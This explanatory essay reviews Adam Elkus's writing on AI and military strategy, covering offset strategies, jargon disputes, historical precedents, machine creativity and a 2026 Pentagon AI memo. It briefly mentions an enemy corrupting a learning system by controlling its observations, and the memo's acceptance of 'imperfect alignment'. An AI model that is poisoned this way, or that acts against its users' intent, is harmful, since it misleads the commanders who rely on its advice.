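# Adam Elkus on AI, war and military strategy

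## Who Adam Elkus is and which debate the essays joined

Between about 2014 and 2016, the strategy analyst Adam Elkus wrote a series of essays on artificial intelligence (AI) and war. Most of them appeared in War on the Rocks, an online magazine for people who work on defence, while the Pentagon was starting to build its plans around intelligent machines. Elkus accepted that AI mattered to war but complained that people talked about it loosely. They said "algorithm" or "robot" without saying which kind, mistook old problems for new ones, and expected too much of computers. Elkus wanted strategists to learn how computation works, as they already learn the ideas of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* is the classic text on military theory.

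### Career and main essays

Elkus studied war before he turned to computing. *Adam Elkus*, a profile from the Washington think tank New America, lists a degree in diplomacy and world affairs from Occidental College and a master's in security studies from Georgetown, followed by doctoral studies at George Mason University in computational social science, which uses computer models to study how people and groups behave. Elkus also wrote a column for War on the Rocks and was a 2015–2016 fellow in New America's Cybersecurity Initiative.

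Elkus explained the change of field in *Towards Computational Strategy (Part I)*, a blog post from the first semester at George Mason. Elkus wrote that game theorists, business scholars and military historians all study strategy, but very few people combine what they know. Elkus had begun learning to program only that spring and called the resulting models, including a simulation of military mobilisation, very crude. A commenter signing as seydlitz89 asked who would use a "computational strategy" and for what, and feared a repeat of what had happened to economics.

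An October 2015 interview, *#Monday Musings*, shows more clearly what Elkus hoped to get from computing. Asked which book best explains strategy, Elkus chose *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots*, which is not about war, explaining that even a simple animal has a hard time deciding what to do next. *Beyond Strategy as a Means to an End* (2014) had already argued that strategists focus too much on whether means match ends and too little on the kind of problem they face.

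The main essays on AI, in order of date:

- *Artificial Intelligence: War's New Grammar* (March 6, 2014) tells defence analysts that robots are only a small part of military AI.
- *War Is A Video Game, And We're Losing* (March 20, 2014) compares the way analysts think about weapons with the rules of strategy games.
- *Breaking the (Algorithmic) Black Box in Security Affairs* (January 7, 2015) objects to the word "algorithm" as policy writers use it and explains how programmers build military knowledge into software.
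- *Man, the Machine, and War* (late 2015) examines the Pentagon's plan to team soldiers with intelligent machines.
- *The Importance of History in Technology and Security Policy Analysis* (December 1, 2015) traces present worries about machine decisions back to Cold War research on chess and rationality.
- *How to Be Good* (April 20, 2016) leaves war aside and asks whether anyone can teach human values to an AI.

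In the same years Elkus attacked the phrase "gray zone", a label for hostile acts kept below the level that would provoke open war.

### The argument about robots

When the first of these essays came out, people in defence were mostly arguing about robots. P.W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009), on the spread of unmanned machines in the armed forces, had set off a long debate about whether war was entering a robotic age, and about the law and morality of letting machines fight. Singer and various co-authors went on to write about cybersecurity, social media and AI. *The Faultline Between Futurists and Traditionalists in National Security*, another War on the Rocks article, described this work as part of boom times for futurists.

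By 2011 the US Army was using more than 3,000 unmanned ground vehicles and had flown more than 400,000 drone sorties in Iraq and Afghanistan, always with a human operator at the controls. These figures come from *The robot general* (Cruz, 2011), an Armed Forces Journal article that Elkus admired. Anthony Cruz, a lieutenant colonel who worked on Army experiments, wrote it just after IBM's Watson computer had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he thought the Army's robot plans overlooked Watson's significance. The Army wanted vehicles to take over dull and dangerous chores, while Cruz wanted a machine that could act as a commander's executive officer, the deputy who keeps track of everything and offers advice. It would sift intelligence from many sources, flag suspicious patterns, store enough terrain data to plan a route without GPS, and steer a swarm of drones too large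 for one person to handle. Cruz also wondered whether machines that direct other machines might one day direct people.

The article is more modest than its title. Cruz's machine mostly makes recommendations, and a human commander decides. Cruz used only nonlethal examples because armed autonomy was too contentious, and admitted that Watson was a roomful of servers that had trouble with puns and had won only 71 percent of its warm-up matches.

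Elkus wrote that Cruz had grasped the true potential of AI, and it is easy to see why: a planning assistant of this kind has no need of a body. *War's New Grammar* builds up to that point by way of a distinction between two research traditions. Strong AI, as Elkus uses the term, tries to reproduce human-like thinking in a machine. Weak AI only tries to get computers to do tasks that people can do, by whatever method works. (The philosopher John Searle, who coined the terms, meant something narrower by Strong AI: the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind.)

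Elkus used spam filtering as an example. One way to build a filter would be to spend years finding out how the human brain recognises junk mail and then copy it. The other is to run a simple machine-learning program, such as one that counts which words appear in messages people have marked as junk and scores new mail accordingly. Nobody believes that this program works like a brain, but that doesn't matter to people who just want a clean inbox. Elkus granted that some researchers do borrow from neuroscience, citing Google's spending on deep learning, but held that even there the aim was a useful product. The public debate about military AI, with its films about machines that become conscious and turn on their makers, was therefore about Strong AI, while the systems that armies were likely to use came from the other tradition.

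The second half of the argument rests on a definition from the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They define an agent as a program that senses its environment and acts on it to score well on a set measure. A robot is an agent with a body, and an agent needs a body only when its task involves moving physical objects. Most tasks don't, such as when Siri, the iPhone assistant, finds a burger restaurant.

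So a defence debate about robots leaves out most of the agents, and Elkus thought it left out most of the problems too. Part of that debate is about whether a machine should ever make the decision to kill. If a person always pulls the trigger, but picks the target on the advice of software whose reasoning that person cannot follow, Elkus asked which of the two is really "autonomous". An enemy might also corrupt a learning machine without hacking it, by controlling what it observes. Programs increasingly work in groups, and Elkus imagined a Pentagon system whose parts are built to maximise separate scores, perhaps because different services had ordered them, and so worsen the performance of the whole. Learning methods that succeed with a single robot often fail with a team, where it is hard to tell which member's action earned a shared success. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem,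 and Elkus could find no discussion of it in writing on future war.

These are good reasons for widening the debate, but they don't show that the argument about armed robots was a distraction. An opaque targeting program matters most when its output directs a weapon, and Elkus asked readers to set aside the question of robots that kill only "for a moment".

Elkus later criticised Russell in *How to Be Good* for treating human values as a technical problem, and argued that the real question was which humans should choose them. Conn (2016) replied for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risk, in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*. Conn objected that Elkus had relied on snippets of one interview, and pointed to a talk in which Russell had listed differences between individuals and cultures among the obvious difficulties. Conn described Russell's views more accurately than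 Elkus had, but wrongly suggested that Elkus did not realise Russell had co-written the field's leading textbook. Elkus's 2014 essay names the book and both its authors.

### Technological determinism

Two weeks after *War's New Grammar*, Elkus turned from the machines to the habits of the people who write about them. Robert Gates, the former defence secretary, had complained that too many Americans saw war as a bloodless, painless video game. Elkus replied that many analysts already thought about war the way game designers do, and that drones and computer models were not to blame.

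Strategy games such as StarCraft have a "tech tree", a fixed chart in which each invention unlocks the next. A player who is further along the chart has better weapons and usually defeats one who is behind, so poorly armed guerrillas pose no threat. Elkus saw the same reasoning among scholars who hold that the weapons of one era favour defence and those of another favour attack, and in warnings that a country without offensive cyber weapons is vulnerable to a "cyber Pearl Harbor". This reasoning is called technological determinism, the view that technology alone decides how armies fight and which of them wins. Elkus credited Chris Mewett, another War on the Rocks contributor, with making the same criticism earlier.

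Elkus's criticism fits some of its targets better than others. The list includes the "modern system", the theory that armies win when small units know how to use cover, fire and movement together. Stephen Biddle, the political scientist behind that theory, developed it largely to counter the view that superior equipment explains victory. Elkus's underlying objection there seems to be to the idea that every army must advance through the same stages, whether those stages are defined by weapons or doctrines.

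### Three offset strategies

In November 2014 Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the search for a new "offset strategy", one that seeks a technological lead to cancel out some advantage of the enemy's, such as a bigger army. He gave few specifics, according to the news report *Hagel Launches 'Offset Strategy,' Lists Key Technologies; Big Role For Bob Work* (2014). The deputy secretary, Robert Work, supplied the content over the following year. Pellerin (2015) reported for the Pentagon's news service that Work and the new defence secretary, Ash Carter, had settled on teaming troops with machines as their best new idea.

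*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a speech from December 2015, gives the fullest account of the plan and presents it as the third of its kind. The first offset came in the 1950s, when the United States used battlefield nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet Union having far more troops than NATO along the border between the two Germanys. It stopped working once the Soviets caught up in long-range nuclear weapons, because using a small bomb in Germany might then lead to a general nuclear exchange, and American leaders no longer believed their own threat.

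In 1973 a Pentagon research programme gave those leaders a choice between pursuing nuclear weapons that were easier to use, such as neutron bombs, and conventional weapons that almost never miss. They chose the guided weapons, which, with the sensors and microprocessors behind them, became the second offset. According to Work, a demonstration in 1977 badly shook the Soviet military, and within five years the head of its General Staff had concluded that such weapons could serve the same purpose as tactical nuclear ones. Work added that this helped to end the Cold War, which may be true, but he was also arguing for a third offset.

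Elkus tells much the same story in *Man, the Machine, and War*, but also explains the theory behind it. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's long-serving strategist, had adapted the idea of a "competitive strategy" from the business scholar Michael Porter. In a long peacetime rivalry, a country following this strategy invests where it is strong and its opponent is weak, until the opponent decides that keeping up costs too much. Elkus also includes something Work left out, which is that some people at the time thought the second offset was dangerous because it sped up combat and handed so much to automatic systems that humans might lose control.

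The third offset grew out of the success of the second. For 25 years, no rival could match American guided weapons. Then, while American forces were busy in Iraq and Afghanistan, Russia and China began acquiring their own, and the technology spread as far as Iran and Hezbollah. A US fleet or air force crossing an ocean to help an ally could now expect missile fire as dense and accurate as its own. In *Offset strategy depends on deterring great powers, Work says*, Pellerin (2016) reports that Work told a forum the plan focused entirely on deterring Russia and China.

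Work's answer had five parts:

- learning machines that spot the signs of an attack, or respond to one faster than a person could;
- computers that help people to decide;
- wearable electronics and similar aids for soldiers in combat;
- crewed and uncrewed vehicles that operate together, as the Apache helicopter and the Gray Eagle drone already did;
- semi-autonomous weapons that keep working under jamming and cyberattack.

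Much of this was modeled on "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as one side. Robert Work often cited a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three PCs beat a field of grandmasters and machines. The Pentagon used the term "human-machine teaming" for dividing a task between a person and a computer in this way.

Work had heard the accusation that this was technological determinism, and he resented it. In the speech he approvingly quoted a colleague who called technology the elixir of military strength, but he also insisted that technology is never the final answer and that new weapons need new units and doctrine. His example was the German army of 1940, which worked out how to combine the tanks, aircraft and radios that other armies also had. Work did not promise a lasting lead either. In the 1970s Washington could count on the Soviets to fall behind in electronics, but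 AI was coming out of commercial firms and would be available to everyone. Elkus made the same point about the lost monopoly, and did not accuse Work of determinism. The doubts in *Man, the Machine, and War* are about whether the teaming would work in practice, given the limits of the machines, the people and the Pentagon's bureaucracy.

### After 2016

Elkus's last known essay to discuss AI at any length is *The Strategy of No Strategy* (2017), written for the blog Ribbonfarm. It discusses programs that play Go and Google DeepMind's interest in StarCraft, but its subject is how people make strategy. Ribbonfarm's author page, *About Adam Elkus*, lists one other essay, on manipulation in conflict. The essays discussed here therefore predate today's language models, and Elkus used Siri as a familiar example of an agent without a body. By January 2026, Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence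 and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* described Pentagon plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on its classified and unclassified networks.

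## Why Elkus objects to words such as "algorithm" and "gray zone"

By January 2015 policy writers were crediting "algorithms" with revoking driving licences, predicting crimes and preventing suicides in the armed forces. Elkus compared this to journalists calling every armoured vehicle a tank. To a computer scientist, an algorithm is any exact procedure that turns an input into an output, and one leading textbook defines computer science as the study of algorithms. A method for sorting names alphabetically and a method for choosing bombing targets are both algorithms. A policymaker who hears that algorithms are dangerous, or that they will win the next war, therefore learns almost nothing about what to regulate or buy.

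Elkus proposed starting from war, which defence readers already know about, and asking how that knowledge gets into a program. The essay covers two ways, heuristics and features.

### Heuristics and features

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that lets a program find a good enough answer without checking every option. Many defence problems, such as finding a submarine in an ocean, have far too many options to check. Elkus gave the example of the countermove heuristic in chess, which assumes that a given move often has the same good reply, whatever the rest of the board looks like. A program that has found a strong reply to a move will therefore try it first when the move comes up again. Programmers could use an infantryman's or an intelligence analyst's tricks of the trade in the same way.

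But the trick may be wrong. Defectors slant their accounts, allied agencies pass on bad intelligence, and Elkus suspected that some long-accepted principles of war were superstition. Even a sound rule can lose something when a programmer turns a lesson from a patrol in the Iraqi city of Ramadi into code.

The harm a bad rule does depends on how the program uses it, a point Elkus did not discuss. In a basic chess search, the countermove heuristic only changes the order in which the program examines moves, so a bad guess wastes time but doesn't change the final choice. Using a rule to discard options is much riskier. A program looking for an enemy column can search the roads first and still get to the forest later, but it will never find a column hiding in the forest if it has ruled the forest out.

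Programs that predict things from past data rely on features, which are attributes of that data. If each record is a tweet, one feature might be whether the tweet contains a certain phrase. Elkus imagined an informant revealing that some trait of a terrorist group predicts its next attack better than anyone had thought. The programmer would then know to include that trait as a feature. Elkus called the choice of features something of an art, and warned that analysts who neglect the context of their data have often misread security problems.

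Elkus illustrated this with a column called ITEM_COLOR, whose possible values are Red, Blue and Unknown. The analyst turns it into a new feature, HAS_COLOR, which is 1 when the colour is known and 0 when it isn't. The same example appears in Machine Learning Mastery's *Discover Feature Engineering*, a programming tutorial that also suggests a separate yes-or-no feature for each value:

| ITEM_COLOR | HAS_COLOR | IS_RED | IS_BLUE | IS_UNKNOWN |
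|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

HAS_COLOR repeats information already in the original column, but with it the program doesn't have to learn from examples that "Unknown" is a different kind of value from the colours. This helps if missing colours mean something. For example, if the records describe vehicles at a checkpoint, and the guards tend to leave the colour blank at night, HAS_COLOR is a rough clue to the time of day.

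If the analyst deletes the original column, though, red and blue vehicles both become 1 and no program can tell them apart. If 30 of every 100 red vehicles and 10 of every 100 blue ones carry weapons, and the two colours are equally common, the program's best estimate for either colour is 20 in 100. Guards who rely on that estimate will search too many blue vehicles and too few red ones. The analyst can avoid this by keeping the original column or by using the three separate features. But extra features make the program more likely to fit coincidences in the data, especially when there are few records. Someone has to know whether colour is likely to matter, and that takes knowledge of vehicles and smugglers more than of computing.

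This part of Elkus's account is somewhat dated, because deep learning systems now work out many of their own features from raw images and text. The tutorial already noted that people cannot easily understand or reuse what such a system has learned.

However, some military systems still use features that an outsider can recognise and question. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, describes the Israeli database Lavender, which is known mainly from journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts. Lavender scores people as possible targets using their phone and messaging patterns, their social media connections and how often they change address. But civilians who flee bombing also change address often. An analyst who knows the area could point this out without knowing how to program, which is the sort of contribution Elkus had in mind.

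### The gray zone dispute

In *50 Shades of Gray* (December 2015), Elkus made the same kind of complaint about "gray zone", a term that has nothing to do with AI. A former head of US Special Operations Command had described "gray wars" as ones in which the parties pursue their aims while keeping the fighting to a minimum, and others applied gray zone language to China's claims in the South China Sea. Elkus objected that the label covered conflicts with almost nothing in common. Russia had seized Crimea with soldiers it denied having sent, while the factions in Syria and Iraq fought openly over major cities and tweeted pictures of beheadings. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, a white paper from Special Operations Command counted only seven of 57 conflicts as declared wars, which left the other 50 in the gray zone.

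Elkus also argued that "gray zone" was a new name for two old ideas, limited war and compellence. The United States did not strike the Chinese mainland during the Korean War, and Britain mostly left the Argentine mainland alone during the Falklands War, yet nobody calls those wars gray. Compellence is Thomas Schelling's term for using force or threats to make an opponent do something (deterrence aims to stop an opponent from acting). A country that knows roughly what would provoke its opponent into open war can keep its misdeeds just below that level. Pakistan did this in the Cold War when it backed Afghan rebels against the Soviet Union, counting on American protection. Elkus complained that by inventing a new term, analysts were ignoring a large body of Cold War research on these problems.

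"Compellence" doesn't fully replace "gray zone". When China builds an artificial island in disputed waters, it doesn't need its neighbours to do anything. It leaves them to choose between accepting the island and starting a fight. Elkus had a word for this too, "salami-slicing", so strategists already had the vocabulary. But replacing "gray zone" takes several older terms, which gives its defenders a reason to keep it.

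Michael Mazarr (2015), a political scientist at the RAND Corporation who had just published a study of the subject, replied a week later in *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order*. He wrote that Elkus was right on both counts, "but only to a degree". He proposed narrowing the term to planned campaigns in which a state that wants to change the international order uses mostly non-military tools, advances gradually and stays below the level that would set off a major war. That leaves out terrorism and insurgency. Mazarr was not even sure that Ukraine counted, given how much violence there was.

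Elkus won the argument about lumping, at least as it applied to how people were using the term "gray zone". Hal Brands (2016), in *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone*, written for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, called the charge "a valid critique". He thought it made no sense to put China's careful pressure in the South China Sea in the same category as the Islamic State's publicised atrocities. But he also thought Mazarr's definition solved the problem, because it lets people say what the gray zone is not. In *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here*, published on December 30, Elkus accepted that Mazarr's version was more coherent than the others.

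The argument about novelty is harder to judge. Mazarr had given two reasons why current gray-zone conflict might be different: nuclear weapons and trade had made states unusually averse to major war, and they now had better tools for acting without starting one, such as cyberattacks. Elkus replied that Hitler's Germany had combined propaganda, subversion and military manoeuvres to take territory in the 1930s without provoking Britain and France, and that China and India had long contested their border by building roads and settlements. He added that nuclear weapons might make such behaviour possible, since Russia could act freely in Ukraine from behind its arsenal. That is a fair point, but it is compatible with Mazarr's, because the same weapons can make Russia wary of fighting NATO and protect it while it attacks a neighbour.

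Mazarr (2016), in *The Strange Debates of Strategy*, then said that the concept was obviously not new and that he only wanted to gather familiar ideas into a coherent picture of what Russia and China were doing. Brands took a middle position, that the tools were partly new and the basic approach as old as war. Lukas Milevski (2024) of Leiden University, in *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?*, judged the novelty criticism unsound because the better gray zone theorists had never claimed to have found something new. Elkus seems to have been right about the history and about the enthusiasts who were demanding new doctrine, but his criticism did little to weaken Mazarr's argument.

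The remaining question was whether the label was useful. Elkus argued that strategists should study what an opponent wants and how it plans to get it, because an opponent can use several methods at once and change them later. Mazarr thought the United States was ill-prepared partly because it had never seen these tactics as a single approach. But he admitted that the evidence for deliberate campaigns was inconclusive and that Russia and China might just be seizing opportunities.

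Milevski (2017), in *Respecting Strategic Agency*, took a position close to Elkus's, arguing that it is better to categorise strategies than wars. Historians still argue over whether Vietnam was an insurgency or a conventional war, even though North Vietnam used guerrillas or large units as it suited. But Milevski also gave an example of harm caused by avoiding a label. From 2003 to 2005 Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, forbade the word "insurgency" for the violence in Iraq. The label was accurate, and avoiding it made the enemy's aims harder to study. American strategy suffered for years because officials could not discuss the threat candidly.

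By 2024 Milevski had a more demanding test than Elkus or Mazarr had used. He held that a useful strategic concept should help someone work out how to win, and he thought the gray zone made that harder. A defender who accepts the rule against escalation has to guard everything all the time, while the aggressor can take any piece left unguarded. The defender can succeed only by leaving the gray zone, either by strengthening the international order, as Mazarr advised, or by threatening real force. Milevski called the early criticism of the concept superficial by comparison, and Elkus indeed never worked through what the concept would lead a defender to do.

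Milevski's main evidence is Ukraine. After 2014 Russia tried to wear down Ukraine's wish to join the West and failed, and in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. Anyone who had classed Russia as a "gray zone" power had reason to expect it to keep avoiding open war. The case favours Elkus's advice, because Russia's aim of keeping Ukraine out of the West stayed much the same while its methods changed completely. It isn't a clean test of Mazarr's argument, because he had doubted that Ukraine belonged in the category. Donald Stoker and Craig Whiteside had already urged strategists to drop both "gray zone" and its European counterpart, "hybrid war", in *Blurred Lines* (2020).

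### The case for buzzwords

Elkus assumed that a new word for an old idea is a waste, but Elena Wicker, who studies military jargon, argued in *Full-Spectrum Integrated Lethality?* (2023) that a new label can free people from habits attached to the old one. Buzzwords also let organisations explore problems that they don't want to admit to having. Wicker credits this point to the management scholar Robert Cluley, who called the benefit a "spoonful of sugar". Cluley's own study, *What Makes a Management Buzzword Buzz?* (2013), found that managers use buzzwords to claim authority, to get things done and to shift responsibility for hard decisions, which makes it harder to know who made them.

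Wicker's best example is "center of gravity", a phrase from Clausewitz. US Army leaders used it while rethinking how to fight after Vietnam and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and in 1986 they wrote it into doctrine. Everyone already knew that an army should look for its enemy's strengths and weaknesses, but Wicker says the phrase changed how American soldiers train and plan. It is hard to know how much of this change was due to the phrase, because an army that had just lost a war might have reformed whatever phrase it used.

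Wicker also acknowledged that in 2018 the Pentagon made "lethality" a test for funding before anyone had officially defined it, and that the Hawaii National Guard ended up presenting its response to a volcano at a briefing on lethality.

Milevski likewise granted that "gray zone" was good at attracting attention and money, whatever its faults as analysis. This answers the complaint about novelty, but not the complaint that the term lumps unlike things together. Military doctrine at least defined "center of gravity", so soldiers could argue about whether a given target fitted the definition. Similarly, alarm about algorithms in general may have led some officials to look at automated decisions for the first time, but they would still have needed to find out which program was making them.

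### From "algorithm" to "AI"

Eleven years after Elkus's essay, Wood and colleagues made a similar complaint about the word "AI", and wanted it kept out of the debate as far as possible. They went through military systems by type and showed that the worries about one often do not apply to the next. A face recognition program might misidentify people from some ethnic groups more than others. A program that transcribes and summarises radio chatter hardly raises that worry, but it could mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. Software that predicts when aircraft need repair may learn mostly from aircraft that came back, because data can be lost in a crash. A tool that helps Pentagon staff search their own regulations raises few concerns.

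Their closer look at individual systems is not always convincing. A South Korean anti-tank missile uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images, which they point out would be less than ten hours of film. But successive frames of a film are nearly identical, so if the makers chose varied images, running time is a poor measure of how much the missile's software could learn. It matters more whether the images include the weather, camouflage and civilian vehicles the missile will encounter. Still, this argument is only possible when discussing a particular missile with a particular training set.

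Research on AI in government has the same problem. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed recent, highly cited papers and found that 31 percent motivated their work with a different kind of system from the one they studied, and 41 percent drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

They also addressed how much detail is enough, a question Elkus had left open. Their test is that a technical distinction is worth making only when it changes the consequences for public values, such as whether a citizen can challenge a decision. The exact type of predictive model rarely makes such a difference. It does matter whether a person wrote the program's rules or the program learned them from data, because people can read a written rule. Readers may still miss the harm in it. Their example is a rule that refuses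 benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which looks neutral but could exclude women on maternity leave. By the same test, for an officer deciding whether to act on a program's advice, the name of the method would matter much less than whether anyone can trace a recommendation back to its reasons.

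## Whether AI is a break with the history of war

Elkus complained, among other things, that people who used the term "gray zone" had forgotten the Cold War. In *The Importance of History in Technology and Security Policy Analysis* (December 2015), Elkus made a similar complaint about futurists who predicted that machines would take over much of the reasoning in war and policing. Many of them assumed that nothing like it had happened before. Elkus replied that predictions about technology and security are often "embarrassingly wrong" and that very few complex problems are completely new.

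Elkus expected armies, police forces and intelligence agencies to hand many more decisions to computers in the near future, because the public wanted more security and governments had no more money to spend on it. But he advised looking for precedents before calling this a revolution.

### Three precedents

The first precedent is the Pentagon's long history of paying for AI. Elkus doubted that many people writing about what is new in AI and security knew how much fights over Pentagon money had shaped the field. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard tool of data science, grew out of work on the atomic bomb. Late in the Cold War, fear of Japanese competition and a list of unsolved military problems led the Pentagon to spend heavily on building true machine intelligence, and the project failed. Military hopes for AI are therefore old, but a failure on 1980s computers is weak evidence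 about what AI can do on later ones.

Elkus's second case is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Elkus discusses it in only two sentences, presenting it as a forgotten lesson in the risks of automating important decisions. The lesson is more complicated, because the Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computerised tracking system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They had a few minutes to use the data, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, and misread it.

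Elkus chose the third case because it is much duller. Researchers at the University of Southern California had built a program that told Los Angeles transit police where and when to check tickets. If a ticket costs $2 and the fine for not having one is $100, a rider who cares only about money will buy a ticket once the chance of an inspection is above 2 percent. But if officers always check the same station at eight in the morning, regular passengers soon learn to travel at nine. The program used game theory to work out how often to cover each part of the system, and then drew up patrols at random. People are bad at choosing at random because they tend to avoid repeating themselves, which makes them predictable. The schedules also had to keep working when an officer stopped to deal with a passenger and missed the next train.

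Elkus pointed out that most riders would never have known that an AI was planning the patrols. So a computer can take over part of a commander's job without anyone noticing a revolution. However, a bad patrol schedule only costs the city some fares, and people worry about military AI because its mistakes could do much more harm.

### War as a video game

The year before, War on the Rocks had published Elkus's *War Is A Video Game, And We're Losing*, in which he looks for the same kind of forgetfulness in doctrine. Half of the essay argues against technological determinism, with the "tech tree" as its main image, and the other half is about how analysts imagine the enemy.

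Many video game opponents are finite state machines, programs that are always in one of a few states and change state when a set condition occurs. A guard might patrol until the player comes into view, shoot, search for a while, and then go back to patrolling. Elkus compared this to a vending machine, which delivers a snack when someone puts in the right money. Players like such opponents because they can learn the triggers and win.

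Elkus thought the US military liked them too. Until the 1980s and 1990s its planning models assumed enemies would keep fighting until most of them were dead, which does not match the historical record. In the Millennium Challenge war game of 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, playing the enemy, sank much of an American fleet with small boats and a barrage of missiles. The organisers were unhappy and refloated the ships. Elkus added scholars to the list, including Robert Pape. He compared Pape's theory that foreign occupation leads to suicide bombing to a square on a Monopoly board. That is a little unfair to Pape, who argued that occupation makes such campaigns more likely under certain conditions, such as when occupier and occupied differ in religion.

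People can make all of these mistakes without drones, because they simplify war in their heads whatever weapons they have. Elkus rejected Robert Gates's complaint for this reason. As a remedy, he suggested playing more games, especially those that make the player take each side in turn.

The examples do show that doctrine can be mechanical without machines. But Elkus was too quick to dismiss technology as a cause. A commander who believes that destroying enough targets will make an enemy give up can barely act on that belief with a force that hits ten targets a day. The theory becomes much more tempting when the force can hit a thousand.

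### What kind of change Elkus accepted

Elkus was inconsistent about how much AI was changing war. In *War's New Grammar*, Elkus wrote that robots were revolutionising warfare and that other forms of AI were having an "equally groundbreaking" effect. By December 2015, Elkus was warning against sweeping calls to rewrite everything.

The title of the 2014 essay suggests how to reconcile the two. Clausewitz wrote that war has its own grammar but not its own logic, meaning that armies have their own ways of fighting but governments decide what the fighting is for. Elkus accepted that war had a new grammar but held that Clausewitz's ideas were as true as ever. The history essay likewise allows for "disruptive shifts in the basic character" of conflict, and calls the period from the late 1700s to 1945 perhaps the most profound. But Elkus rejected the idea that a new weapon changes the nature of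 war.

The precedents can't rule out a very large change. Ferguson (2025), in *Ghost in the Machine*, describes how 334 American bombers burned Tokyo in March 1945 and killed more than 100,000 people. The raid was a clear precedent for Hiroshima five months later, but the atomic bomb was still a break with the past because a single aircraft could now do damage on that scale.

Failed forecasts have a similar weakness as evidence, because a forecast can be wrong about the consequences or date of a revolution even when the revolution is real. Michael Ferguson, a US Army officer and historian, has collected many failed forecasts. American newspapers of the late 1940s wrote about "push-button warfare" shortly before American soldiers were freezing in Korean foxholes. In 2017 a British intelligence analyst predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025.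 In 1955 some people wanted the Air Force to absorb the Army because they thought nuclear weapons had made land warfare obsolete. They were wrong about land warfare but right that nuclear weapons had changed a great deal.

The record is a good reason to start out sceptical of any particular forecast, but judging the forecast still requires looking at what the new machines can do.

### Whether creativity can be programmed

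Elkus ended the history essay by saying that creativity, innovation and novelty "cannot be programmed". He wrote that they have to grow out of contact with a complex world, through experiment and repeated failure, and that humans were "still far better" at this than computers. In a footnote, he credited the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who had argued in a book that great discoveries rarely come from aiming at a fixed objective.

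Three months later Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In the second game it played the now famous Move 37, which it estimated a human would have about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. Nobody had programmed the move. Kania (2017) explains in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that AlphaGo had learned first from the games of human experts and then by playing against itself. Self-play is experiment and repeated failure on a scale no human player could match. AlphaGo therefore fits Elkus's account of where novelty comes from, but undermines the conclusion that computers are bad at it.

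Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, disagreed. In *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence*, Payne (2016) argued that AlphaGo was calculating and that people saw creativity in it only because they couldn't explain its moves. To Payne, creativity involves reflecting on what an idea means, which AlphaGo could not do. He added that Go has an enormous number of positions but only one simple type of move, whereas strategy is full of ambiguity. He expected AI to matter sooner in narrower military tasks such as logistics, flying and making sense of large amounts of data.

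Lee won the fourth game with new tactics and a move that one champion called the "hand of god", according to Slate's *Be Like Lee* (2016). But AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, the next year. Kania reports that Chinese military thinkers held high-level seminars on the matches and saw them as evidence that AI could help to command armies.

Mathematics is a harder test, because a proof can draw on any idea that anyone can state precisely. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in the field. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*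 that independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day and confirmed that the steps were valid. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates writes that he thinks this may be mathematics' Move 37.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, reply that a proof should give people insight, and that this one doesn't. McBurnett quotes another mathematician, Kevin Buzzard, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This objection is similar to Payne's, and it is reasonable as a view of what mathematics is for. But it doesn't make Elkus's claim right, because a result that no human had proved in more than 160 years is new, whether or not anyone yet understands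 it.

The claim that humans are far better than AI at novelty is no longer true in general, but it may still be true where failure is expensive. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that AI models had failed to match a method for training AI that humans had recently developed.

One plausible explanation is that wrong ideas are easier to detect in some fields than in others. A Go program gets the result as soon as the game ends, and Lean rejects a faulty step at once. A training experiment takes time and money, and its result can be ambiguous. Testing ideas is harder still in war, where a general may wait months to learn whether a plan worked, and the enemy will have changed by then. If this explanation is right, Elkus and Payne had better reason to doubt machine strategists than machine creativity.

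### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

By then the Pentagon had adopted the opposite view of how much was changing. In a memo of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, said that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". It ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven projects to lead the way. One would use AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another would turn intelligence into new weapons "in hours not years", and a third would give commercial AI models to all three million military and civilian staff.

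The memo's "Speed Wins" section requires suppliers to make their newest models available to the military within 30 days of public release, and creates a board that can waive internal rules that cause delays. It also tells staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning the use of systems that may not do quite what their users intend.

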